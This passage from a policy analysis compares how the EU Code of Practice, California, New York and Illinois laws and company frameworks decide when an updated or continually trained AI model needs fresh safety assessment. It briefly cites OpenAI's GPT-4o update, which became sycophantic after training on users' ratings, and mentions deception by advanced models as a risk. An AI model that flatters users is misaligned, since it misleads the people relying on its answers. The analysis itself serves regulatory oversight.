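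If the version passes, the provider doesn't need independent evaluators for that risk and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the version to monitor it. If the version passes for every risk the provider has identified, the six-month deadline no longer applies. The provider also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model.

This seems well suited to quantised models and to updates that only strengthen safeguards. It is less useful for most commercial updates, since companies usually change a model to make it better at something. A version that is better at programming might still pass the comparison for biological weapons but fail it for cyberattacks.

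The comparison requires a provider to run tests showing that the model's abilities have not increased, but for tendencies the provider only has to know of no dangerous difference. The GPT-4o update might have passed, because OpenAI had no test that would have revealed the change in its behaviour. The Code requires providers to allow a wide enough margin for uncertainty, but this doesn't help if nobody has measured the behaviour.

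Small increases could also accumulate. Suppose each weekly version scores half a point higher than the last on a test of hacking skills, and the margin of error is one point. If the provider compares each version with its predecessor, all of them pass, and after 20 weeks the score has risen by 10 points. If it compares every version with the same reference model, the third version fails. The Code appears to require the second method, because only a fully assessed model, or one that predates the Code, can serve as a reference. The Code would be clearer if it expressly barred a version that had skipped part of the process from becoming a reference model.

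A reference model can lose its status, for example after an incident shows that it was less safe than the provider thought. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference or carry out the work it skipped. That is a long time for a model with millions of users, although the provider must still respond to any incident.

### Measured progress in company frameworks

AI companies began setting their own rules for when to test models before any law required it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises to add safeguards. A company that relies on these thresholds has to test often enough to notice when a model approaches one.

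Anthropic's 2025 policy called for full testing after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so if a new method achieves the same result with half the computation, each unit of computation counts double. Preliminary tests came first, then a comprehensive evaluation that included trying to draw out dangerous abilities as an attacker would. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then decided whether the model needed stronger protection.

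OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so these figures may not match current practice.

The scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used gives a rough idea of how much a model would improve between such tests. Doubling the computation would lower its average error by about 10 per cent, a fourfold increase by about 19 per cent and a sixfold increase by about 24 per cent. These intervals are quite wide, and a company using the longer ones needs a larger safety margin because a model could cross a dangerous threshold between two tests.

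For a continually developed model, the time limit matters more than the multiple. By October, the total computation used for the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier had reached about 1.7 times its January level. Even if better algorithms had doubled the value of all that computation, the total would have been only 3.3 times the January level, so a fourfold trigger would not have required a test. A trigger of six months of fine-tuning would have required one in the summer or autumn, depending on when the company started counting.

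Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had undergone comprehensive testing. This is a better design than a rule that considers each update alone, because small improvements add up until the next comprehensive test, so a company cannot avoid a new assessment by splitting a large improvement into several releases.

A trigger based on measured progress would not have prompted a new assessment of the GPT-4o update unless the update happened to come at the end of a six-month period. Even then, the tests would have been mainly for dangerous abilities. Outsiders would also find it difficult to check a trigger based on effective compute, because the company has to estimate how much its own unpublished methods have improved. SB 53 does not require a particular multiple or interval.

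### Changes approved in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices and other regulated products often know in advance what they will want to change. If regulators approve the planned changes together with the original product, manufacturers do not have to repeat the whole approval process for each change.

The AI Act requires many high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or guide medical treatment, to undergo a conformity assessment before they go on the market. This assessment checks that they meet the legal requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain that Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

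Article 43(4) applies the same idea to systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification, and so does not require a new assessment, if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the time of the first assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan, for medical devices that use AI. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

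Suppose a program looks for tumours in lung scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners if it still finds at least 95 per cent of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. Extending its use to children would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

This works because the program has one purpose and doctors can largely agree on the right answers. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the definition of substantial modification does not transfer directly. They still consider whether a provider could foresee certain kinds and amounts of change and put measures in place to keep the model compliant, especially if it learns from users' feedback.

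One way to decide whether an update needs a new assessment would be to calculate, before release, the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can do this and are sceptical that anyone will develop one soon. Deep learning, the method behind today's large models, generally offers no guarantee that a developer can predict the effect of new data before seeing it. Experiments by Cao and colleagues support this doubt, since even repeated runs of the same fine-tuning gave very different results.

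A plan could still be useful without such a prediction. It could specify the tests every update must pass and the results that would require the provider to restore the previous version. The provider would then test each update after training and before release. For a model that changes weekly, this may be the only practical way to check every version, because the provider can automate the tests and agree the limits beforehand. However, the regulator would be approving a procedure and would have to make sure the tests were broad enough.

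The plan would also have to cover how the provider trains the model. If a plan had listed the permitted reward signals, OpenAI would have had to justify training on users' ratings for the GPT-4o update separately, because that signal was new. A plan that required only good test results and a trial with a few users would probably have allowed the update. More ratings from the trial users wouldn't have helped much, since people tend to rate flattery highly.

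The EU Code already requires parts of such a plan. In the Model Report, a provider must describe the techniques it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. But the AI Office does not approve these intentions, and describing a change does not excuse the provider from assessing it.

### An approved update that disturbs other systems

An update can stay within its plan and still cause harm elsewhere. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a research centre whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, illustrates this with a hospital that uses four AI systems from different suppliers:

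- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications within 30 days of an operation.
- System B advises on the dose of anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients afterwards and warns staff if their condition worsens. It gives earlier warnings for high-risk patients and later ones for low-risk patients, to reduce false alarms.
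- System D uses the warnings from System C to help allocate beds and decide when patients can go home.

System A's supplier then recalibrates it on newer data from more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows an approved plan, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But Systems B and C may now receive scores that differ from the ones their suppliers used when validating those systems.

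A more accurate score could make care worse. Suppose the old System A overestimated the risk for elderly patients and gave a typical 80-year-old 12 per cent, while the new version gives a more accurate 8 per cent. System C treats anyone above 10 per cent as high-risk, a limit its supplier chose using the old scores. The same patient no longer counts as high-risk, so System C waits for a larger change in pulse or blood pressure before it alerts a nurse. System D may then send the patient home too early.

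A trigger based on checking each system separately would miss this, because System A kept to its plan and nobody changed the other three. CERRE asks how the concept of substantial modification should apply when risks come from the interaction of several systems, and who should be responsible. As a partial answer, System A's plan could require its supplier to announce a shift in the system's scores, even when accuracy improves. The hospital could then run old cases through all four systems together before accepting the update. Only the hospital can see the whole chain in this example, although it may lack the staff to test every supplier's updates this way.

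General-purpose models create the same problem on a larger scale, since one model can be part of thousands of products. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer uses a system that screens job applications, and the supplier replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version that significantly changes the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the supplier's original assessment anticipated the change or the change fits the exception for systems that continue to learn. A supplier can avoid later assessments by describing future changes broadly at the outset, though this takes more initial work.

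That choice is harder if the supplier doesn't know when the model changes. If a company rents a model over the internet and the model's name stays the same, it may first notice an update when its results shift. Model developers can reduce this problem by offering dated versions that stay the same for a fixed period, so that customers can test a new version before switching. But customers then also keep the old version's faults for longer, so an urgent safety correction may have to reach them before they have finished testing.

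### How the triggers treat the same updates

The table applies the triggers to four updates of a model that all the rules cover. The column on measured progress uses Anthropic's 2025 figures.

| Update | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Measured progress | Advance plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weekly update with recent news | Probably no new report | Lighter checks, unless they reveal a material change | No test yet | Allowed if the version passes the agreed tests |
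| A new reward signal, as for GPT-4o | Depends on the developer's own test | Full assessment if the provider has reason to expect a material change | No test yet | Outside the plan if the plan lists permitted signals |
| A web browser and payment account for an unchanged model | Unclear, since the weights are the same | Full assessment before release if the change is material | No test | Outside the plan unless it mentions these tools |
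| Six months of small weekly updates | Depends on which version the developer compares | New report if the model is among the provider's most capable | Full test | Allowed unless the plan also limits the total change |

The EU Code handles the widest range of changes, mainly because it combines a regular deadline with a test of whether the earlier reasoning still holds. Its weakness is that the provider decides whether a change is material, and often must do so before running the tests that would show whether it is. Requiring a short set of tests for every update, including tests of refusals and sycophancy, would make that decision less dependent on the provider's expectations. California's trigger is vaguer, but it serves a different purpose, since it determines when the public receives information.

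### Government access before release in the United States

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for another kind of review, in which developers give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. Access can last up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, so the wait before a public release could be longer. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence.

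The order does not specify whether an updated version of a covered model needs a new review, and the public can't check the framework for an answer. The administration finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still unpublished. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

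Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the White House framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. American models with published weights are exempt, and presumably so are most of their derivatives. People familiar with the framework told the newspaper that developers and the White House might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

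The first reviews took place before the framework was complete. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad release. Two weeks before the June release, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The think tank argues that the threat of such controls makes the framework voluntary in name only. If it is right, developers have a strong reason to care whether an update needs a review, even without a legal duty to undergo one.

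A 30-day review of every update would not work for a model that changes weekly. Four or five unreleased versions would be under review at any time, and a security fix could wait a month. Reviewing only the first version would be much easier, but after the review a developer could use reinforcement learning to make the model far better at hacking, which is the order's main focus.

A better rule would be to repeat the cybersecurity test for significant updates and begin another review only if the score had risen by a set amount. This would fit the order, which already uses test results to decide which models are covered. The new score would have to be compared with that of the last reviewed version, for the same reason as in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The obstacle is that the test is classified, so a developer can't run it on its own models and may not know how close they are to the limit.

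Export rules have long set simple public limits, such as on the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a similar public screen for AI models, combined with "detection of material post-training changes" and a maximum review period, after which the developer can release the model by default. It is currently undefined when the 30-day period starts, what justifies extending it, and what happens when it expires.

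A public screening test would let a developer check every weekly version itself and contact the government only when the result changed materially. It would also show the developer how to stay just below the limit, so the government would still need to run its classified test on some versions that passed.

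## Regulating the developer instead of each model

A company that updates its model every week has to keep deciding whether the latest version differs enough from an earlier one to need a new report or assessment. A law could avoid much of this by placing duties on the company based on its size or spending. Those duties would apply all year, however many models the company had and however often it changed them.

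This is entity-based regulation, which is common in American banking and insurance. It is easy to confuse with two other approaches:

- A rule for model families treats a group of related models, such as all the versions made from one base model, as a single unit.
- A combined rule applies to a company only if the company passes one test, such as a revenue limit, and has also trained a model that passes another, such as a compute threshold.

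California, New York and Illinois all use combined rules for their heaviest duties.

### Rules for a family of models

Casper and colleagues mention regulating developers or "model families" instead of individual models. Two models fine-tuned from the same base often behave alike, so applying every requirement to both could be redundant. But sometimes they behave differently, and the researchers don't say how a regulator should handle those cases.

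Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, suggested a partial answer in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comment on a draft report to California's governor. They would apply a requirement to only one of several similar models if applying it to all of them would just produce duplicate paperwork. Rules meant to prevent a particular risk might also have to cover derivatives and distilled models. A developer with a medical and a programming version of one base model could then describe the shared training data once but would test each version's refusals separately. This division makes sense because Cao and colleagues found that versions of one base model can differ greatly in how often they refuse harmful requests.

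The European Commission's lifecycle rule already treats a provider's own versions much like a family, and its problems show the limits of regulating models by family. A regulator still has to decide which family a merged or distilled model belongs to, so it must define what counts as a new family instead of a new model. No single party can answer for a family whose models belong to thousands of companies and hobbyists, as the derivatives of Qwen do.

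### The case for a company test

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, makes the fullest argument for entity-based regulation. It proposes that a law on the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Its sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Research is covered if it aims, expressly or foreseeably, at models with broad abilities comparable to or beyond those of a typical person. The $1 billion threshold is illustrative, and lawmakers could choose another figure or count only spending on computation.

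The argument starts from the claim that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better the longer it reasoned about a question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Although o1-mini beat many leading models at programming and mathematics, SB 1047, the California bill vetoed that month, would almost certainly not have covered it. Caputo (2025) likewise warned that rules built around ever larger pre-training runs would work less well if developers stopped relying on such runs. Arnold and Bernardo reply that, given the same amount of compute at the time of use, a model with more training compute still tends to perform better. Both points can be true, because compute may rank models fairly well on average and still put an important one on the wrong side of a regulatory threshold.

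Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect training compute to become harder to define. The EU now has answers to some of the questions they raise, such as whether synthetic data and failed experiments count, but not to others. Suppose a developer uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient architecture, then trains a new model that therefore stays below the threshold. It is unclear whether the new model should count as regulated because a regulated model helped to design it. The answer might depend on how much the human researchers contributed.

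They feared that American states would settle such questions differently, so that a model could be covered in one state but not another. This has mostly not happened. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. The three states use the same wording for what counts towards the total, so they also share its ambiguities.

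A law could instead cover models with demonstrably dangerous abilities or tendencies. The objection is that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and a law that applied only after a developer found a dangerous property would reward developers for not looking. This is a good argument against relying on companies' own tests, but a weaker one against tests that a government runs itself, as the US National Security Agency now does for hacking skills, because a developer can't avoid a bad result by skipping the test.

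The strongest argument for regulating the developer is that some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal committee. It might also own two models that are dangerous only together. In one of the paper's examples, a powerful autonomous model lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons, while a weaker model has it. Assessing each model separately could miss what they can do together.

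These examples justify duties that cover a company's activities as a whole, but they don't show that the company's spending has to determine whether the law applies. A law can use a compute threshold to select companies and then regulate their security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this would bring many of the benefits they want and call it a possible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the drawbacks of a compute threshold.

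Their last premise is that companies change more slowly than models and are easier for legislators to follow. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal controls can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a manufacturer usually can't make a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory.

The comparison with banks fits a model that a company runs on its own servers and keeps changing. It fits published weights less well, because the original developer's later conduct has little effect on copies others hold. A spending threshold also goes out of date as AI budgets grow, though probably less quickly than a compute threshold.

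### What California's working group concluded

A month before the Carnegie paper appeared, a group of experts convened at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom had reached a more sceptical view of company tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sorts thresholds into four kinds, according to what they measure:

- the developer, for example its number of employees;
- the cost of the model, which includes training compute;
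- the model itself, for example its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities;
- the model's impact, for example its number of commercial users.

The working group recommended choosing the kind of threshold that fits a law's purpose. A law meant to protect start-ups could sensibly exempt firms with few employees, whereas one meant to prevent misuse should use a threshold based on what models can do. The group also asked how early a developer can know that the law will apply, how easily anyone can measure the quantity used, and whether outsiders can check it. A threshold based on training compute lets developers know early whether the law will apply.

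The report concludes that generic thresholds for developers "seem to be generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". They could miss important companies, since DeepSeek was a relatively small firm when it built an influential model, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by number of employees. They could also cover huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

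This criticism applies to ordinary measures of company size. A threshold based on spending on advanced AI research would not cover a supermarket chain merely because it was large, but it could still miss a capable developer that spent little.

Like Heim and Koessler, the working group thought that compute thresholds might work best as a first filter. It also said that rules for derivative models and continual development would be essential to keep duties proportionate, but it did not propose any.

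Arnold and Bernardo agreed that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were better than company thresholds for the time being. They too would follow a compute filter with capability tests, and they recommended giving smaller companies fewer duties instead of continuing to argue over one threshold. For example, a small developer might have to report on its model but not run all the evaluations expected of a large developer.

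### Spending or revenue

If a law tests the company, it matters whether the test measures spending or revenue. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue for revenue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has an interest in exempting them.

One of their objections is to thresholds based on the cost of training a model. If one company spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another company $40 million to pre-train, it is unclear whether the fine-tuned model cost $10 million or $50 million. A company-wide spending test largely avoids this problem, because it counts each company's total spending without dividing it among models.

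Their other objection does apply to the Carnegie proposal. AI start-ups raise and spend large sums before they earn anything, and the investors estimate that up to 90 per cent of a model's true development cost is spent before the final training run. A billion-dollar spending threshold could therefore cover a start-up with almost no customers.

Whether a revenue threshold makes sense depends on its purpose. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford lawyers, auditors and a safety department, but it is poor evidence of danger, since a laboratory can have a highly capable model before it has anything to sell. Research spending is a better sign that a company is working at the frontier, but somebody has to decide which research counts, and a private company may not publish the figures.

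### How three states combine the tests

California's SB 53 uses compute to determine which developers it covers and revenue to determine how much they have to do. In the current text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

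The definition counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI, so a conglomerate that trained one frontier model would be a large developer from the start. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing laboratory whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2027 would take on the heavier duties in 2028.

The legislature raised the revenue limit from $100 million while it was considering the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). It wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the legislature's finding that such companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation might then be necessary.

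New York, too, originally used compute to define a large developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced the compute test with California's revenue threshold. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also no longer include the earlier clause on distilled models, so New York now treats these models as California does.

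The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, follows the same pattern and adds compulsory audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Test for any duties | Frontier model above 10^26 operations | Same | Same, with a slightly different definition of the developer |
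| Test for heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Additional duties for large developers | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, regular reports on risks from internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | The same, plus a yearly disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly independent audit |

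Illinois's different definition could matter for companies that modify other developers' models. In California and New York, only a person's own computation counts toward making them a frontier developer. In Illinois, a frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" of such a model. Those specifications count computation from both the original training run and later changes. A court could read the definition as covering a company that takes another developer's model past 10^26 operations, even if most of the computation was not its own. A court could also read it the opposite way, and the legislature may not have intended the difference.

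A test that combines compute and revenue affects how many companies have heavy duties as computation becomes cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. If the forecasts are right, more small developers will pass the compute threshold, so the revenue limit will increasingly determine who has to publish a safety framework.

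### Four cases

The differences are easiest to see with figures. All four companies here are invented.

1. A large developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and spends $10 billion on AI research. It trained its main model with 3 × 10^26 operations and updates it every week, using about 10^23 operations each time.
2. A small firm has revenue of $50 million and spends $200 million. It downloads an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and retrains it with another 4 × 10^25, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26.
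3. A laboratory has revenue of only $20 million but spends $1.5 billion of its investors' money. It has trained a very capable model from scratch with 2 × 10^26 operations.
4. A retailer has revenue of $100 billion and spends $20 million on AI. It fine-tunes an open-weight model of 2 × 10^26 operations, using 10^22 operations of its own.

The table shows two versions of a pure company test, because revenue and spending give different results. The pure model test covers anyone who releases a model whose total computation, including any by earlier developers, exceeds 10^26 operations. The combined test is California's.

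| Case | Spending above $1 billion | Revenue above $500 million | Model above 10^26 operations | California's combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's weekly update | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, with the heavier duties |
| Small firm retraining an open model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Low-revenue laboratory | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered, with only the lighter duties |
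| Retailer that only fine-tunes | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Every test covers the large developer, but the tests treat its weekly update differently. A pure model test requires deciding whether the update has produced a new model. Under a company test, the developer has duties either way. California's law falls in between because the developer always needs a safety framework but needs a new transparency report only if it considers the modification substantial.

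The small firm shows the main weakness of company tests for derivative models. It has done half as much training as the original developer and produced a model above the threshold, but its spending and revenue are too low to meet those tests. It also falls outside California's combined test because its own 4 × 10^25 operations are too few. In Illinois, it might have the lighter duties if the definition is read broadly. The EU would treat it as a provider with systemic-risk duties because it exceeded the one-third threshold and the total is far above 10^25 operations.

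A spending test gives the better result here because California's law doesn't require the laboratory to publish a safety framework or summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, even though its model may be as capable as a large company's.

The retailer is the kind of company the California working group worried about. A test based only on revenue, or only on the model, would impose frontier-safety duties on it for a trivial amount of fine-tuning. A test that combines the two avoids this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) similarly concludes that companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers under New York's law.

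If better methods let a laboratory match the capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations and a budget of $300 million, none of the four thresholds in the table would apply.

### Splitting a company to avoid the rules

A developer might divide its research among several legally separate companies so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long dealt with such manoeuvres. Courts can "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners, and banking and labour law both have tests for when to treat connected companies as one. Because there are so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to evade the rules would also be easy to notice.

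This argument is mostly convincing for companies with a common owner, but a statute should still make the point explicit. The sample text covers "an individual or entity" and doesn't mention affiliates. The state laws add affiliates' revenue together, so moving sales to a sister company would not help a developer.

California's law refers to affiliates only when it defines large developers, so the gap for two companies that each stay below 10^26 operations of computation seems to apply to two subsidiaries of one company as well. New York and Illinois reduce this risk by defining a "person" to include a group acting in concert. This wording could also cover two independent companies that plan a model together. It would not normally cover the small firm in the second case, which only downloaded weights that someone else had published.

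Casper and colleagues propose a similar solution for counting computation. They treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners can't avoid a threshold by passing a partly trained model from one to another.

### Duties that still attach to a model

Even if a law applies to companies rather than individual models, somebody eventually has to test, describe or withdraw a particular model. The problem of deciding what counts as a new model may return at that stage.

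Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by changing what triggers a disclosure. A covered developer would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or offering to customers, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. Its duties would be the same whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

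They apply the same idea to published specifications of how a model should behave. A law could require every publicly available model to have an up-to-date specification. The developer could write one for all its models or several for different products, so the regulator wouldn't have to decide how many models there were.

This removes arguments about names, but the developer still has to judge whether a gain in capability is substantial, which is much like judging whether a modification is substantial. The two researchers accept that such changes would still be hard to detect and measure. An update like OpenAI's April 2025 change to GPT-4o might not have needed a separate disclosure, because it brought no large gain in capability and the company had not expected serious harm.

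For a continually developed model, the regular report is therefore the more dependable part of the proposal. It would cover a slow accumulation of small changes even if the developer thought none of them important. However, a law could require regular reports without using a company test. The EU Code of Practice does something similar with its six-month reports on a provider's most capable models.

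Some duties in the state laws already work this way. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year and normally send summaries of risks from internal use every three months. In Illinois, an independent auditor will also check each year whether a large developer has complied and assess its internal controls. A weekly model update does not restart or postpone any of these duties.

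### Small developers with dangerous models

The most serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models made by companies that no spending or revenue threshold would cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating the largest developers would not be enough. They argue that regulating them would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would pose their own risks, such as more sophisticated deception, and would help governments understand what was coming.

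They admit that they have no very good answer for anything behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms had the dangerous technology, a separate set of company rules might work. If the technology spread further, governments could restrict who may possess powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without international cooperation. They have more confidence in protecting critical infrastructure against attacks, partly by using advanced AI for defence.

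A law could add a capability test to the company test. Ball and Ramakrishnan briefly consider covering any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities or tendencies, though they advise caution while the evidence is so disputed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a broader definition of frontier AI, which includes general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a wide range of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. A law using that definition would cover the efficient laboratory that no threshold in the table covered, and the standard would rise automatically as AI improved.

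For the same reason, it would stop covering a model that fell more than a year behind, even if the model were still dangerous. A regulator concerned about biological weapons would need a fixed test of a model's ability to help make them, and would need to apply it to small developers and modifiers as well as large ones. Regulators could limit the burden by making the test cheap and requiring a full assessment only when a model's result came close to the limit.
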